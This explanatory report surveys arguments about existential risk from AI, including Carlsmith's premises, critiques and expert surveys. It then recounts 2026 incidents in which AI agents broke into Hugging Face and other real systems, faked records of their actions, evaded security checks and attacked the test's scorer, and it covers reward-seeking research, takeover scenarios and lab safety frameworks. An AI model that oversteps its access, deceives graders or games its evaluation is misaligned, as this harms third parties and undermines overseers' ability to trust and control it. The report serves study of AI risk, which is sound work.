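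Yann LeCun rejects the link between intelligence and a drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution favoured this drive in social animals, and that a machine would not have it unless someone built it in. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will crave power for its own sake. It is less effective against instrumental convergence, because the furniture agent would seek power only as a way to sell furniture.

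It is harder to explain why the agent would go as far as taking over. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to pursue it because that would take time and he might fail. An AI system might likewise find a modest amount of power useful and a takeover not worth the risk. Researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide range of goals would seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges two of the best-known attempts. Carlsmith has since conceded that his report paid too little attention to the trade-offs of seeking power.

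Gallow's argument weakens as AI becomes more capable. Many more people would become billionaires if they could do it in an afternoon with no risk of failure. Similarly, more AI systems would attempt a takeover if it were that easy and safe, and only some of the many systems in use would have to try.

Developers might also train power-seeking out of AI systems. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because penalising visible power-seeking during training might work well. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that AI could learn human values well enough without learning them perfectly, much as image generators learned to draw convincing faces. Unlike an image generator, however, a planning system with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide the flaw by behaving well in tests and waiting to pursue that goal. Carlsmith considers such deception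 possible but unusual, since the system would have to care about what happens after its release and avoid being caught.

### Could people stop them?

Carlsmith expects smaller failures, such as AI systems stealing money or manipulating people on a large scale, before a trillion-dollar one. Governments and companies could respond by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems, much as several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. This is one reason he gave the fourth premise 65% rather than a higher probability. He also thought that the systems' abilities might be limited, and that companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake.

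Efforts to prevent this outcome could still fall short. A company that accepts a slower or more expensive model for the sake of safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some misaligned systems might behave well for years after release, until they had a good chance of taking control. Faster progress would leave less time to learn from each failure.

Even a very damaging AI system would face opposition. Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report stressed that such a system would emerge in a world full of other advanced AI, much of it working for the defenders. Rival countries and companies already keep one another in check, and rival AI systems might do the same.

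Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that an AI system could easily defeat humanity, mainly by thinking better than people do. It could earn money anonymously online, hire people to do laboratory work, and produce tiny machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and kill everyone at once. He thinks such abilities would arrive suddenly, because a design for these machines that is 90% right wouldn't do 90% of the damage.

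Carlsmith replied that most technologies start out poor and improve. The first aeroplanes, for example, flew only a few hundred feet. He also found it much harder to describe how AI could take over without exotic technology or unlimited hacking ability. Such technology remains speculative, but hacking ability of that kind is less far-fetched than it was in 2021.

A takeover could also rely on people. Carlsmith's list of methods includes paying them, blackmailing them and spreading mistrust. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on a November 2026 lecture by Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He said that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and confuse the public about what was happening. People might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or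 the technology companies. In this scenario, misinformation, another of the three dangers, helps an AI system take over.

Carlsmith's last premise, that disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, is the least contested. He doubts that very intelligent systems would discover what is right and create a good future without us. For example, a program whose goal is to lose at chess would only get better at losing if it were cleverer. He accepts that people might one day choose to share power with AI, but the premise is about disempowerment that nobody chose.

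### Why multiplying steps can mislead

The usual objection to Carlsmith's method comes from people who think his answer is too low. Yudkowsky illustrates it in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* with a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

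Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, says people make three mistakes when they estimate an event's probability by dividing it into stages. They don't raise their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has won four contests is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the chance of winning the fifth is better than even. People also overlook other routes to the same result. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

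Carlsmith had anticipated these problems. He used conditional estimates, acknowledged that catastrophe could happen without all six premises, and tried a version with only three. Its estimates of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%, but this agreement is a weak check because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid. Jeff Kaufman, whose own calculation Yudkowsky had criticised, wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

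Carlsmith's 5% total is the product of six estimates, so small errors in them can change it a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to under 2%. Using his own high and low estimates, Carlsmith got totals from 1% to 40%. Twelve reviewers gave their own totals, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with half at 2% or below.

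*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If someone lists ten separate ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each a modest-sounding 5%, the probabilities add up to 50%.

### The case that catastrophe is likely

Soares reached the 77% using Carlsmith's three-premise version. He gave 85% to people being able to build such systems by 2070, 95% to alignment being the harder path, and 95% to the resulting systems causing an existential catastrophe. Most of his hope lay in the technology taking longer than he expected.

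Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Companies train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, so nobody chooses exactly what goals the systems end up with. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligent system with strange goals would use the Earth's resources for its own purposes and kill people as a side effect. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they couldn't learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

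Soares also thinks Carlsmith was wrong to multiply the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe. Soares sees survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right, so he thinks a sceptic should have to list the steps to safety and multiply their probabilities instead.

The comparison with evolution is only partly convincing, because developers can at least try to look inside a model, find an unwanted goal and retrain it, and no such process corrected human desires as they evolved. Much depends on whether lessons from today's models will apply to far more capable ones. Developers have many chances to get alignment right if those lessons apply, but they may have only one if a superintelligent system behaves differently once it no longer needs human approval.

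### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but took decades to spread. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They also distinguish sharply between capability and power. A model may be brilliant at planning, but it can move money or run a power station only if someone gives it access. People can withhold that access until the model has proved reliable, and can limit any damage with audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, all without first solving alignment.

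*Existential and/or Normal Technology* locates the central dispute in this chain from capability to loss of control. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are much less likely than he thought. AI's slow effect on employment so far fits their account, since companies haven't reorganised quickly.

Other evidence weakens their case. They predicted that AI would not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Claude has since raised charitable donations by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did, although the sums were a few pence and giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests. They also assume that people will be patient about granting AI systems access. But competition encourages companies to grant it early, and an AI system that is good at hacking can take access that nobody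 gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

*AI is not normal technology* objects that slow effects don't make AI similar to earlier inventions. Electricity also spread gradually, but unlike AI, it couldn't make plans. In a passage quoted by Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that because they reject "fast takeoff", they see no need to imagine a world further in the future. Their essay is therefore a stronger argument that superintelligence won't arrive suddenly than that people would be safe if it did.

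### How harms could build up

Carlsmith deliberately left out catastrophes that don't involve misaligned AI seeking power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, which are sudden takeover or extinction, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society over the years. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. None is existential by itself, but eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived, such as a long failure of the electricity grid, causes an irreversible collapse.

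*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how AI could disempower humanity without any collapse. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need humans to spread them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can neglect human interests with fewer consequences for themselves.

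In a hypothetical country, AI does most of the paid work, and the government, once funded mainly by taxes on wages, now depends on taxes from a few AI companies. It decides to cut pensions. A general strike would once have stopped the trains and emptied the treasury, but the trains now run themselves and few people have wages to tax. Citizens can still vote, so they ask their AI assistants whether the cuts are necessary. The assistants belong to companies that would have to pay for the pensions if they weren't cut, and they give polite, well-sourced answers in favour of the cuts. The next government finds it even easier to ignore voters.

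In this country, job displacement has removed people's bargaining power and manipulated information has weakened their resistance, although no AI system has escaped or disobeyed its owner. If this continues until people can no longer recover their influence and most of what they could have achieved is lost, it meets Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Misinformation, job displacement and existential risk would then be stages of one process, a more detailed version of Amodei's worry about democracy.

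So far, there is evidence of at most the beginning of such a process. American unemployment is 4%, and eight weeks of hidden chatbot persuasion barely changed anyone's views on basic income. Losing economic power also may not mean losing political power. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries, yet politicians are wary of upsetting them. Slow change also gives people time to react, for example by taxing AI companies heavily or sharing out their ownership.

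Kulveit and colleagues reply that losses in one area reinforce losses in the others. Companies with more economic power can influence politics and culture, which makes it harder to pass the taxes. A country that insists on keeping humans in charge might fall behind one that doesn't. The pensioners vote in a system that still depends on working citizens to staff its offices, police and army, which may be part of why their votes count.

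The weakest part of the argument is the claim that disempowerment would be permanent. Societies have recovered from collapses, and people have won rights from governments that didn't want to grant them. Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and his colleagues, gives good reasons to think that AI could make recovery harder, but neither shows that it would become impossible. A developer can't prevent this kind of disempowerment by aligning its models, because it could happen even if every system did just what its owner wanted.

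### What experts estimate

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

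The answers also depended on the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean answer of 14.4% for the next 100 years. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and had them exchange arguments for months. The two groups still disagreed widely. Some more recent surveys sampled people with a strong interest in the subject, such as the audience at a Harvard event and the attendees of a summit on existential risk. Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

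| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Predates capable AI agents |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% | Predates ChatGPT; leaves out disempowerment |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% | The same |
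| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Mean 50.5% | People chose to attend because of the subject |
| 59 attendees of an existential-risk summit, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25% | Most already work on such risks |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 10% | Models learned from human writing |

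The language models' estimates varied much less than the researchers'. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' ran from 0% to 100%. This agreement is weak evidence because the models trained on much of the same text, including earlier surveys and arguments. Extra reasoning barely changed their estimates.

AI has advanced a great deal since the 2023 survey, so its 5% figure may no longer reflect what researchers think.

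### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened a Toronto lecture series organised by Geoffrey Hinton by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would run the world, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed.

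A week later Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he changed his mind partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

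The warning deserves attention because Christiano helped invent the main method of training models from human feedback, and because OpenAI has little to gain from a board member's call to pause work on better algorithms. But it is still one person's judgement. Skill at mathematics is good evidence for Carlsmith's first premise, though we can infer little from it about whether AI would seek power or succeed in taking it.

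Headlines also made the warning sound more certain than it was. The line beneath Wells's headline says AI will "probably kill most of us". Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover. He also thought an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but that could be true even if the probability of dying that way were well below 50%.

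### What the probabilities can tell a reader

Estimates of AI risk can differ because people are estimating different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46%, Bengio at 20% and Amodei at 10% to 25%. But Christiano's figure, from a 2023 post, is his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future soon after building powerful AI. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22% in the same post. The 46% also assumes that nobody slows down AI development. A useful estimate therefore has to specify the outcome, the deadline and what people do in the meantime.

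The numbers above are all degrees of belief, not frequencies calculated from past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, since forecasters lack both comparable past events and an established theory. Their argument is a strong reason not to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A government that ignores the estimates is still relying on an unstated estimate of its own.

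Even a low estimate of the risk can justify a lot of effort to reduce it. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means 80 million expected deaths, which by most counts is more than died in the Second World War. But anyone can assign a small probability to an imagined disaster and do the same calculation, so people who cite the 1% still have to give reasons for it.

Events will only slowly show which estimates of the risk are right. Suppose a reader gives an even chance of being right to two forecasters, one who puts the risk of takeover next year at 10% and another who puts it at 1%. If the year passes without a takeover, the first forecaster's chance of being right falls only from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%, because both thought a takeover unlikely. Carlsmith's individual premises are easier to check than his overall estimate. Researchers can already test whether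 models hide their aims or resist being switched off, and the results should change a reader's estimate of the third premise long before anyone knows whether the sixth is true.

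## What do current AI systems show about loss of control?

Some current AI systems take harmful actions that nobody asked for, and carry on even after acknowledging in their written reasoning that the actions are out of bounds. In 2026 this led to computer break-ins at real companies. The systems were trying to complete tests, and investigators have reported no attempt to gain lasting power over people. The break-ins are direct evidence of misalignment and hacking skill, but any conclusion about human extinction has to be inferred from them.

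### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the safeguards it puts on its products.

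Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found ways to communicate on an unauthorised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

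Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and soon worked out the flags without using the flaws. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the answers, would also check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

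OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so they gained nothing from the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, although early reports had made them sound innocent. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking". The investigators also found that ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

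The agents did practise deception, mostly against machines. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked records of what an agent had done, though all the fakes the investigators found were small trials. Agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn more about the scorer. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, which may partly explain this behavior.

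The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for these findings, using it to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. That model had taken part in the attack, so they couldn't rule out that its analysis was deceptive. The reasoning a model writes down is also an incomplete guide to what drives its actions. The basic facts of who attacked what are much more certain than the motives.

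### Damage and missed warnings

Wijk and colleagues did not examine the damage, so the best accounts come from the two companies. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords, keys and some internal data. They copied some private data into public datasets. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's own code, but the change never went into use.

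Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data when it published the disclosure on 16 July. Agents later also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

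OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff found similar activity after a security alert and decided that the test could continue. In early July, the security team cleared the board while repairing the service that hosted it, but the leaders of the response did not understand what the agents had been doing. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had built a new board by the next day.

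The attack wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during hacking tests, without other agents encouraging them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, each involving a single agent. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests, which an outside partner had built, connected to the real internet.

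In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers worldwide install from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised they were real. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely.

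Anthropic first described these events as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. It later decided that it had trusted those statements too much. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with edits that made the evidence of a real internet clearer. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

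Anthropic blames two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

In all four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The cases are therefore less alarming than one in which a system plots against its developers. However, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, so a model that conceals nothing during an attack may still not answer frankly afterwards.

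The finding also covers only those four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic is assessing its own models, though METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

Such behaviour seems to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to attack anything real, so the search is weak evidence of what it would do given the chance. Anthropic tested that by recreating the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only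 after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

### Reward-seeking

The agents at Hugging Face went to great lengths to score well, and their training may help explain why. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what people want, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, a tendency called reward-seeking.

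Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tackled this problem by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

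The researchers tested versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. A model that follows its developers' wishes should break the promise more often when the leaders want the task finished, while a model that seeks reward should do so more often when the grader rewards finishing it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
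|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore far more sensitive to the grader's apparent preferences. It also followed those preferences over its own developers' wishes, sometimes while acknowledging the conflict in its reasoning.

The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because if they had said only that the grader liked a certain style of code, a helpful model might have assumed that users liked it too. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders). On short coding tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also found that training a different model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86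 percentage points.

The experiment is a limited guide to today's products. OpenAI's o3 dates from 2025, the versions tested had no safety training, and the tasks were mostly about code. The rise in reward-seeking also varied from test to test. Still, OpenAI found a related pattern in its newer research model: attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common during one of the training runs behind it. Some of those attempts earned a reward, which would have encouraged more of them.

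Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards scores well across many kinds of task. Based on a simplified mathematical model, *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided that training is varied enough.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model makes 1,000 successful attempts during training. If they are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, training strengthens each task-specific trick about 100 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds, it strengthens each one only once. Working out what the grader wants can help with every task, so training could strengthen that habit up to 1,000 times in either case.

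This is a prediction about training, and honest effort to follow instructions also works in many settings. Which habit a model learns may depend on how often graders reward something the developer didn't want. If so, developers would do more good by fixing faulty graders and impossible tasks than by making training less varied, which would also make models less useful.

Reward-seeking differs from a desire for power. A developer who controls the grader can steer a reward-seeking model, perhaps quite reliably. The danger is that the model's good test results are no longer evidence of good intentions, and nobody knows what it will do when it expects no grader. A very capable model might also try to take control of the scoring. The agents at Hugging Face were already looking for ways to tamper with their scoring.

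### Early signs of escape, or bad engineering?

Some people see the 2026 incidents as early signs of AI systems that could escape human control. OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". On this view, the attack matters because no human directed it, hundreds of agents organised it together, and the company running them took more than a week to find out. More capable agents with a more dangerous aim might do the same and be much harder to stop.

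This reading does not easily explain how narrow the agents' aims were. They were trying to pass a test, and some of them wrecked their own runs to help others pass. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek access and resources, as these agents did. It also predicts that agents will usually try to keep running, though one might reasonably sacrifice itself if others shared its goal. Most of the agents' deception was aimed at a scorer, and when Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents waited for the access to return.

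Others treat the incidents mainly as failures of test design and engineering. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, left out its usual safeguards and overlooked warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's technical report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events.

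OpenAI's follow-up tests give this view some support. Its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic likewise believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

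But a connection to the internet explains only how Claude could reach a real company, not why Mythos 5 kept attacking as the evidence became clearer or why OpenAI's agents continued after writing that they were out of bounds. Better monitoring may not catch every such case. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

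Companies will make engineering mistakes again. If a model is safe only when every safeguard around it works, a configuration error can cause a loss of control. Most plausibly, bad engineering gave misaligned models the opportunity to do harm. Better engineering can make such incidents rarer and less severe while researchers work on the misalignment, but it becomes less reliable as models get better at finding flaws in the safeguards.

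### What this means for the existential argument

The evidence bears most directly on the first three of Carlsmith's six premises, described in the previous section. It strongly supports the first, that people can build capable systems that plan and understand their situation. It also supports the second, that there are incentives to build them, since OpenAI deliberately trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

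The third premise is that systems which avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that merely look worth using. The incidents and the reward-seeking study both make this more likely, because models from two leading companies acted against their developers' wishes and ordinary training can encourage such behaviour. The improvement in newer Claude models makes it less likely. For a reader already certain of the first two premises, Carlsmith's other estimates give a total risk of about 10%. Raising the third premise from his 40% to 60% would increase that to about 15%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that evidence about alignment can change the estimate considerably without settling the question.

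The fourth premise requires power-seeking AI to cause more than $1 trillion of damage. The Hugging Face agents gained a limited form of power that nobody had given them, access to computers, but the known damage was far below that amount. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and prompt corrections. The July attack was one of those failures, but OpenAI missed warnings, which suggests that companies may learn from such failures slowly.

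Current AI systems provide almost no evidence about the last two premises, that AI permanently disempowers humanity and that this is an existential catastrophe. The speed of the Hugging Face attack does make hacking a more believable part of a takeover. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents went from a first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. But a takeover would also have to overcome people's efforts to stop it. An agent that tried to keep its access after its task ended, or to stop people from switching it off, would be stronger evidence.

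## How do the three categories shape what companies test, fund and restrict?

Frontier labs delay models or add safeguards mainly because of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. They handle misinformation with usage rules, account bans and labels, and job displacement with research and proposals to governments. No frontier lab appears to make a model's release depend on how many jobs it might displace.

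### From a capability threshold to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's bar for catastrophic risk is much lower, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage.

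In biology, a model counts as High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools of 2021 did. It counts as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can run the whole production process through laboratory equipment without a person.

When OpenAI wants to release a new model, staff run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses requests, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. The biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. If the results are unclear, experts can run slower studies, some in real laboratories. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then uses the results to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

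If it has, staff write a report that lists each way the harm could happen, the safeguards against it and the evidence that they work. For misuse, they might argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring would catch an attacker in time, or that only trusted users will get access. The committee then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision.

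Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. But in 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what the Critical safeguards should be, as the blog AI Lab Watch noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified them.

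This gap became important in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and monitoring while Astra was already in development. It had launched the model by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described the release.

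Reaching the highest threshold therefore changed how OpenAI handled Astra but did not stop its release. A threshold sets conditions for going ahead, and the company that wants to go ahead judges whether it has met them.

OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the rival. It makes little sense for a company to lose customers to a more reckless one if the danger is the same either way, but if every lab had such a clause, each would only have to be a little more careful than the least careful lab.

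### Persuasion in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long one-to-one conversation, and that a model could make it almost free. It defined four levels:

- Low: as persuasive as a low-quality article;
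- Medium: as persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person;
- High: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent";
- Critical: able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI's rules barred it from releasing a model whose risk was still rated above Medium after safeguards, so it would have had to withhold any model that still rated High for persuasion. In 2024, it rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's writing just above the threshold for Medium.

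Today's models would probably rate higher. AI that out-argues world-champion debaters is far more persuasive than a conversation with a randomly chosen person. It is hard to say whether it matches a "country-wide change agent", because OpenAI never defined the phrase and most of the measured effects fade within months. If OpenAI had kept the category, it might by now have had to argue publicly about whether its models were too persuasive to sell.

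It dropped the category in April 2025. From then on, it would track only dangers that met five criteria:

- plausible: someone can identify how the AI would cause severe harm;
- measurable: tests of the model closely track its potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new: nobody could have caused it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021;
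- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without specifying which it failed. The evidence on misinformation and jobs suggests the following answers.

| Criterion | Persuasion and misinformation | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, but indirectly, for instance through false health advice in an epidemic | Yes |
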